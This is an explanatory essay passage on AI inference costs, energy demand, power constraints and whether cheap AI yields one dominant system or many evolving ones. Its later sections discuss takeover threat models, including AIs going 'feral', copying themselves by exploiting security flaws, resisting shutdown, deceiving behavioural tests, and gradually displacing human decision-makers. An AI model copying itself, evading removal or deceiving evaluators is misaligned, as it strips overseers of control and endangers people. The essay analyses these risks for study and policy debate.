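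Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying the price per token by the number of tokens each model used. They find that the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year between April 2024 and November 2025. For a set of science questions, the estimated fall was 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5. For software engineering they had only 13 data points, and the interval was so wide that prices might have risen. High scores became cheaper much faster than low ones. On the science test, the price fell 31-fold a year in the top range of scores and 1.7-fold in the bottom range.

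Roodman and Bye base their figure of 13-fold a year on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In their most striking example, one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75% on the science test in January 2025 for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The price fell about 80-fold a year, far above the average, because prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score. Roodman and Bye estimate that they fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge a premium. If so, some of the early decline comes from shrinking profit margins rather than falling costs.

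Their claim that no other transformative technology has become cheaper so fast is less well supported. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that their data on ordinary computing end in 2001, and that they measured AI prices only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier years. A reader of their article, Nils Lehr, adds that investors let AI companies sell at a loss. Prices could then fall faster than the cost of providing the service, but only until the investors wanted their money back.

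| What the study prices | Estimated change in a year |
|---|---|
| A token from the same model (Zhu) | 7% cheaper |
| A token at constant capability (Zhu) | 40% cheaper |
| A fixed score at the lowest price (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| A fixed score at the lowest price (Roodman and Bye) | 13 times cheaper |
| The same test on the best model available (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3 to 18 times dearer |

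The gap between 40% and 13-fold is too large to have one cause. Zhu averages over the whole market, while the fixed-score studies track the cheapest model that reaches a given score. But when Zhu tracked the cheapest capable model, its price per token fell by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the capability threshold. The rest of the gap must come from the choice of tests and dates, and from differences in how many tokens models need.

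Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so Zhu couldn't use them to tell whether models had become more or less wordy. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch's data. This inconclusive result doesn't contradict the 13-fold estimate.

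The table's last row is compatible with the others because a given score gets cheaper, but developers spend more than they save to reach a higher one. OpenAI spent around $3,000 per task on one set of visual puzzles in 2024. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better result takes a hundred times as much of it, so the best result costs ten times more. When they held the cost of a run constant, scores on the science test improved about half as fast.

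Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that rising bills do not mean the best AI is becoming too expensive to be worth using, because models now take on longer tasks that would also cost more if a person did them. It estimates that a leading model costs about 3% as much as a person on tasks where it succeeds half the time, and that this percentage has not been rising. At that success rate, each success takes two attempts on average, which raises the cost to about 6%, and someone has to work out which attempt succeeded. For a long task, that check could easily cost more than the computing.

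Harder tasks may also need more steps, no matter how good the model is. Epoch AI, replying to the philosopher Toby Ord's worries about rising inference costs, agrees that further training lets models do new tasks largely by making good use of longer outputs. It expects efficiency improvements to offset some of this cost.

### How total energy use rises

AI's total energy use has risen even as its efficiency has improved. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that electricity demand from data centres grew 17% that year, while total electricity demand grew 3%. Demand from AI-focused data centres grew 50%. If the energy per task fell tenfold across all their work, they must have done the equivalent of 15 times as many tasks as the year before.

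Yudkowsky's comparison with the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper light led people to spend more on lighting, applies here too. Let *u* be the energy per task, and suppose that the price of a task falls in proportion to *u*. If the number of tasks people want varies as u^(−ε), then:

total energy ∝ u × u^(−ε) = u^(1−ε)

The exponent *ε* measures how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose *u* falls tenfold. If *ε* is 0.5, total energy use falls by about two-thirds. If *ε* is 1, it stays the same, and if *ε* is 1.5, it more than triples. A value of about 1.18 would produce the 50% rise of 2025. But models also improved that year, and people would have wanted more of them even at the old price, so this figure isn't a measurement of *ε*.

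People also use AI differently now. The IEA calculates that answering all the world's conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use. But generating video, reasoning at length or acting as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, nearly double the 2025 figure and roughly 3% of the world's electricity. That implies annual growth of about 14%, slightly slower than in 2025, partly because of shortages of equipment and grid connections.

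### Cheap power that nobody can deliver

A low price per kWh doesn't help a developer who can't connect to the grid. The largest AI data centres now need close to a gigawatt, according to Epoch AI, about as much as a million American homes. A utility may have to build lines, transformers and power plants before it can supply a data centre that size, and the IEA says that planning systems are strained by the number of applications.

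The rented machine shows why developers care more about the date of connection than about the price of power. It earns $21,900 a year and uses $876 of electricity. Paying double for power would cost a developer another $876 a year, while waiting a year for a connection would lose $21,900 in rent. Even if the higher price lasted ten years, it would cost less than half as much as the wait. A month's wait would lose only about $1,800 in rent, so avoiding it is worth paying double only if the higher price lasts less than about two years.

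Some American developers are therefore planning their own gas-fired power stations. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of onsite gas could be supplying data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. But an AI data centre's demand can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, and to supply it reliably a developer has to build 30% to 70% extra generating capacity. Developers also have to wait for gas turbines, because orders rose 70% in 2025. Satellite images suggest that only about a fifth of the projects have begun clearing land or building.

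Where power is limited, efficient chips are worth much more than the money they save on electricity. A site's maximum calculations per second equal its power supply divided by *e*, the energy per calculation. A chip that halves *e* would save the renter in the example only 2%, but it would let a site with a fixed power supply do twice as much work.

Even unlimited power would not remove every bottleneck. The IEA also reports a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027.

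### Claims of a hard limit

Some researchers think energy limits could stop machine intelligence well before it surpasses people. In their preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan argued that the energy use of present-day semiconductors "will prevent" superintelligence. In the published version, *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), they instead call present computing technology a "significant if not insurmountable barrier".

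Their argument is that computers use energy orders of magnitude less efficiently than brains, and that a superintelligence would have to outdo a large population of people rather than one person. A simplified version multiplies the two:

power needed = 20 watts × N × k

where *N* is the number of people the machine must match and *k* is how many times more energy it uses than a brain for the same work. Matching a million people with *k* at 1,000 would take 20 gigawatts, or about twenty of today's largest data centres. With *k* at 1, it would take 20 megawatts, which is quite modest for a data centre. Almost everything depends on *k*.

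Recent prices suggest that *k* is already low for some kinds of work. GPT-5.6 Luna answers a PhD-level science question for $0.0004. At $0.10 per kWh, that buys 4 watt-hours of electricity, so the model uses no more than this unless OpenAI charges less than it pays for power. A human brain uses 4 watt-hours in 12 minutes. If a person spent half an hour on the question, their brain would use 10 watt-hours, which puts *k* at 0.4 or less. This estimate leaves out the energy for training, and multiple-choice questions suit machines. *k* could be much higher for learning a new job or controlling a body. But computers are no longer orders of magnitude less efficient than brains at every intellectual task.

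Stiefel and Coggan's conclusion is also narrower than the word "hard" implies. They call superintelligence highly unlikely in the foreseeable future on current computer architectures, and suggest computers modelled on biology as one possible way around the energy barrier. Anders Sandberg, in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, had answered an earlier claim of this kind by saying that few if any AI developers think they must keep to current architectures. He added that superintelligence would be a difficult problem even if it took a long time to arrive. An energy barrier like this is a reason to expect delay, and that barrier gets lower each time chips or software improve.

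Physics does set a minimum for one operation, erasing a bit of information. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this must release at least

E = k_B × T × ln 2

of energy as heat, where *k_B* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a joule can pay for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures, the figure in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*. Even if every calculation erased a thousand bits, the limit would be over 100,000 times more efficient than Nvidia's B200.

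Engineering limits will matter much sooner. Forethought cites an Epoch estimate that present chip technology has room for about a 200-fold improvement in energy efficiency. At 30% a year, chips would reach that limit in about 20 years. Further gains would then need a different technology, perhaps reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits and so isn't bound by Landauer's minimum. None of these limits restricts *n*, because a better method can do the same task with fewer calculations even if chips stop improving.

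### How far the comparison with richer diets holds

Cheaper electricity is the most literal counterpart of cooking or a richer diet, since all of them make energy easier to get, but it is also the change that matters least for machines. In the simple model of brain growth, the best brain size was *b*/*c*, the benefit of brain tissue divided by its cost. If food had been the entire cost, halving the effort of getting it would have doubled the best size. When electricity is 4% of a machine's cost, halving the price of electricity reduces *c* by 2% and raises the best size by about 2%.

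Most of the fall in the cost of a given AI task has come from better software, which is more like a better-organised brain than a better-fed one. This is why AI could become much cheaper while electricity prices rose. Cheap power alone is therefore unlikely to do for machines what cooking may have done for hominins.

The comparison works better where power is scarce. A data centre that is already using its whole connection can't run more machines at any price, just as a hominin with no more food couldn't support a larger brain. A new power line makes growth possible, as a better diet may have done. But a brain can't cut back in a lean season, whereas a developer can pause a training run. The IEA suggests that grid operators could connect data centres sooner if the centres agreed to use less power when supplies are tight. A data centre that can do this could grow to fit the power available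 for most of the year, and shut down during the week when supplies are tightest.

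## Whether cheaper intelligence means many intelligent systems

When AI tasks get cheaper, people will run more of them, but not necessarily on more kinds of AI. Many developers might train separate systems for their own purposes, or a few might run millions of copies of the same models. The owner of the best system might also get control of so much of the world's chips and electricity that nobody else could compete. Human evolution produced several large-brained species and only ours survives, which is a reason not to assume that AI systems will be varied.

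### How a first arrival blocks later ones

Species that depend on the same limited resource often can't live together for long. In the 1930s the biologist Georgii Gause grew two kinds of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, on the same food. Each thrived alone, but one died out when he put them together.

Ecologists explain this with R*, the lowest level of food at which a species can keep its numbers steady. An established species multiplies until it has reduced the food to its own R*. A newcomer can then multiply only if its R* is lower.

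A second technological species would fail this test at the start. It would begin with crude tools and little shared knowledge, as our ancestors did, and its brain would take hundreds of thousands of years to evolve, while human technology changes within decades. People would already be farming, logging or building on much of the land it needed, and could stop it from developing without noticing it.

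More food would not help such a species much, because humans would take most of it. Artificial fertiliser greatly increased harvests in the twentieth century, and the extra food went mainly to people and their animals. *The Selfish Machine?* puts humans and livestock at more than 96% of the mass of the world's mammals. More energy can therefore make a dominant species more numerous without making room for another.

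Arriving first isn't always enough to stay dominant, though. Neanderthals lived in Europe long before the modern humans who replaced them. An early arrival can block rivals that have to start out weak, but may still lose to one that is already stronger when it appears.

AI developers compete for chips, and a chip that one company buys is unavailable to the rest. Rivals can often copy an idea, though, and using an idea doesn't use it up. No leading developer has come close to taking all the hardware either. According to Epoch AI, the leading labs don't use most of the world's AI compute, although growth at OpenAI and Anthropic could change that in the next few years.

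### Creating, imitating and running a model

The cost of entering the market depends on the newcomer's goal, and building the best model is by far the most expensive. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Most of a developer's compute goes on experiments rather than on training the final model, because researchers have to find out which ideas work.

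An imitator can skip some of those experiments. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. Imitators can also train their own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. About 4 billion tokens of answers from DeepSeek's R1 model were enough to pass on much of its reasoning ability. A full training run uses trillions of tokens, though the models that learned from R1 had already been through their own basic training.

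Distillation works less well when the imitator is small. On PhD-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation also only helps a developer catch up with the leader, and overtaking the leader requires better ideas of its own or more compute. Leaders can protect their position by restricting access to their best models.

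Running a model that someone else has published is much cheaper. The user needs only hardware and electricity, or can rent both. How much a newcomer can do this way depends on how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters secret. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the average lag since January had been four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability, the same gap as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

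OpenAI took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so the lag in months can understate the difference in ability. A follower may match a score the leaders reached only recently, just after they have jumped ahead again. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, a later finding from October 2026. Distilled models may also do better on well-known tests than in general use, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

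With a lag of this size, a new entrant can get a capable system cheaply, but not the best one. A small company can build a product on a model that would have been among the world's best half a year earlier, and a criminal can use the same model. Epoch AI also reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, published but not yet sent to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

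Access also depends on developers continuing to publish their models. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but Meta later moved towards closed ones. Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek's success. If the strongest open developers stopped publishing, newcomers would fall further and further behind, even if running a model kept getting cheaper.

### What a four-month lead is worth

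A lead measured in months matters more when progress is faster. Suppose the length of task that AI can do doubles every *d* months. A follower that is *L* months behind can then do tasks shorter than the leader's by a factor of:

2^(L/d)

If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, as METR measured, the leader can do tasks twice as long as a competitor four months behind. If AI research accelerated until the doubling time was one month, the same lag would mean tasks 16 times as long. This is only an illustration, since Epoch measured the lag with test scores and METR measured task lengths. But it shows how a lead that seems harmless now could become decisive even if the lag stayed at four months.

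Followers could also use AI to speed up their research. But Epoch AI points out that companies with more compute can run more of the best AIs on research, so the gap in ability could grow even if the gap in compute did not. This is the most plausible way for a first arrival to shut out the rest. It requires imitation to become slow compared with progress, which has not happened so far. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14.

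### How many copies could run

The number of copies that a site can run is limited by its power supply:

number of copies = available power / power per copy

Epoch AI's September 2026 figure for the largest AI data centre is 946 megawatts. That site could run about 946,000 copies of an AI system if each needs 1 kilowatt, 94,600 if each needs 10 kilowatts, or about 9.5 million if each needs 100 watts.

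The 1 kilowatt figure is an assumption, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. A leading model is usually too large for one chip, so it runs on several. But those chips can serve many users at once, which reduces the power used per user. Cooling also uses some of the site's power.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* uses the supply of memory for AI chips to estimate that chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once worldwide with leading models, or billions with efficient open models. At 1 kilowatt each, 171 million agents would need 171 gigawatts, about three times what all the world's data centres used on average in 2025. The top of the range therefore seems to assume considerably less than 1 kilowatt per agent.

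One AI copy is also not equivalent to one human worker. To estimate how many people's work AI could do, Epoch AI compares the number of tokens AIs process in a day with the number a person effectively processes by reading, thinking and writing. Using GPT-5 as its example, it estimates 7 million digital workers, but only for tasks that AI can already do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, projects that by the end of 2027 one company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That would be equivalent to 50 million people thinking at normal speed, though the forecast assumes large improvements in efficiency first.

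### Why copies are not independent systems

A million copies of one model have the same learned parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Even copies working for opposite sides in a lawsuit could overlook the same precedent.

Statisticians can express this as an effective number. Suppose the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. Averaging the answers of *N* copies is then as informative as averaging those of this many independent systems:

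N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

If *r* is 0.1, the 946,000 copies are equivalent to about ten independent systems, and a second data centre would not raise that number. If *r* is 0.5, they are equivalent to two.

If every system were a copy of one model, a hidden flaw could also make them all fail at once. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that varied AIs would be more resilient, just as farmers plant several varieties of seed so that one disease can't destroy the whole field. The developer could correct every copy with one update, but only if it still controlled them. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from the computers of people who have downloaded it.

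Copies can become more different if their users retrain them, and open-weight models make this easy. But retrained copies of the same model still have much in common. The number of independent systems is therefore closer to the number of models that developers have trained separately than to the number of copies, and even some of those models were trained on one another's answers.

### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

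Hendrycks expects there to be many AIs that differ from one another, and he thinks this is a danger in itself. He relies on the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which don't require genes. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others.

AIs seem to meet all of these conditions. They differ in their goals and in how well they plan. Developers base new models on old ones, or at least reuse the data and methods that worked. And people copy successful systems more than unsuccessful ones. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Browsers with more useful features replaced Internet Explorer, and Microsoft then adopted the technology behind Google's Chrome.

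He expects this process to favour selfish systems. One company might tell its AI never to break the law, and another might tell its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will sometimes make more money, and other companies will copy it. A system that is hard to switch off without disrupting the business is also more likely to still be running next year. The AI doesn't have to intend any of this, just as a lion that kills another male's cubs doesn't intend to spread its genes.

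The mathematics of selection shows what the argument has to establish. Let *z* measure how selfish a system is, *w* how many successors it leaves, and *w̄* the average number of successors. If successors resemble their predecessors exactly, the average level of selfishness changes in each generation by:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if the more selfish systems leave more successors, and negative if they leave fewer. Lewontin's conditions guarantee that selection happens but don't determine the sign of the covariance. Hendrycks's examples are reasons to think it will be positive.

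His definition of selfishness makes this claim too easy to satisfy. He counts behaviour as selfish if it increases a system's own propagation, often at the expense of others, so a helpful, obedient AI that spread because customers liked it could count as selfish. The claim is alarming only if *z* means something like a willingness to harm or disobey people. Whether that willingness helps an AI spread depends on who decides which AIs get copied.

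Even a small advantage could matter if generations are short. Suppose 1% of AIs are willing to harm people, and each leaves 5% more successors than an AI that isn't. They would make up half of all AIs after about 94 generations. That would take 31 years with a new generation every four months, or about three months with a new one every day. Hendrycks expects AIs eventually to design their own successors, which could make generations very short.

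### The domestication reply

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes selfishness likely. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, resemble their parents, and differ in how many puppies they have. Yet breeders have made most dogs friendly, partly by killing those that attacked people or not letting them breed. In the equation, people made the covariance between aggression and number of descendants negative.

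Boudry and Friederich judge whether something is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. By this test, cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Today's AIs are domesticated, because people decide which models to train, release and withdraw, rather than leaving models to compete in the wild.

Competition between companies need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers want to survive and regulators enforce standards. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about nuclear power. Both are good counterexamples to the claim that competition always makes technology more dangerous. But a crash harms the airline's own customers, and everyone hears about it. An AI that breaks into a stranger's computer to finish a task may still satisfy its customer. Customers select for what they notice and care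 about, so protecting everyone else requires laws and inspections.

Boudry and Friederich add that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People breed some dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for killing.

### When the reply would fail

Selecting AIs protects people only if they can see what they are selecting. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in a million tasks. It has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests. If 946,000 copies then each do a hundred tasks a day, there will be about 95 dangerous failures every day.

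A deceptive AI would be harder still to select against, because it could behave well during tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI must already be selfish to deceive people in order to avoid being selected against, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but it would not help people who had produced a selfish, deceptive AI in some other way.

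The reply would fail completely if AIs began to copy themselves without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. They agree with Hendrycks that such AIs, competing for computers and money, could evolve to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They add that very intelligent AIs might plan their own successors rather than leave them to blind selection. That would weaken the argument from natural selection, but humans would have lost control either way.

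The disagreement in 2026 is mostly about how close AI is to Darwinian evolution. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *Evolvable AI*, published in April by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, warns that AI systems capable of it may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their objection that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, whereas developers select AIs for intelligence, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry answers that chess programs became far better than people without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it could hardly have become uncontrollable.

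They also argue that so many users copy and alter open-weight models that the situation resembles an ecosystem more than a farm. Boudry replies that thousands of separate breeders also produced the many kinds of dog, and that users' different aims make it less likely that all AIs will evolve in the same direction. He is probably right about the average AI, but a single careless or malicious user could release an AI that copies itself.

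Müller and his colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they did so by exploiting security flaws. They accept that this isn't evolution yet, because the copies would also have to differ in ways that their own copies inherited. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable test for when a system has crossed from breeding into open evolution.

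Once AIs were evolving freely, attempts to remove them could make them harder to remove. Suppose a clean-up destroys 99.9% of a million copies. If the thousand survivors double in number every day, there will be a million again in ten days, all descended from copies that escaped. The next clean-up would probably be less effective, as happens when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic.

A feral AI would need computers to run on, and each fall in the cost of running a copy increases the number of machines it could use. A model that runs only on expensive servers has few places where it could run undetected. But in 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the leading models from a year or less before.

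Boudry thinks AIs will probably go feral at some point, but that the result would be a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He admits that humans are an exception, having driven many large animals to extinction, and the gorilla argument rests on that exception. His better point is that people would have well-behaved AIs to help them, while the mammoths had no such help.

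### Which outcomes threaten human control

A single leading system would be most dangerous if AI advanced much faster than competitors could imitate the advances. Its copies could then outnumber and outperform everyone else's systems, and they would all share any flaw in its goals. Even perfectly obedient copies would give their owner enormous power over other people. This outcome is unlikely as long as open-weight models remain only months behind and doublings also take months.

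A competing population of AIs would threaten people even if none of them were far ahead. According to TechRadar, Müller and his colleagues warn that self-replicating AI would eventually divert resources people need to survive, such as energy. But it would first have to evolve outside human control and keep finding hardware, while people and their own AIs tried to stop it. There is evidence that AIs can copy themselves, but not that they can do all of this.

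Gradual displacement is the most likely of these threats because it requires neither a runaway leader nor an escape. In Hendrycks's account, people check an AI's decisions carefully at first, find nothing wrong for months, and then stop checking to save money. Later they give it access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse become less competitive. The domestication reply doesn't address this threat, because obedient and useful AIs are the ones people would hand decisions to.

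Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 25 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Tractors and cars replaced them without any hostility or competition for grass, because farmers no longer needed them. People are in a much stronger position than horses because they own the machines, make the laws and can keep certain jobs for themselves. These advantages protect them only while enough people understand the work well enough to notice bad decisions and take the work back.
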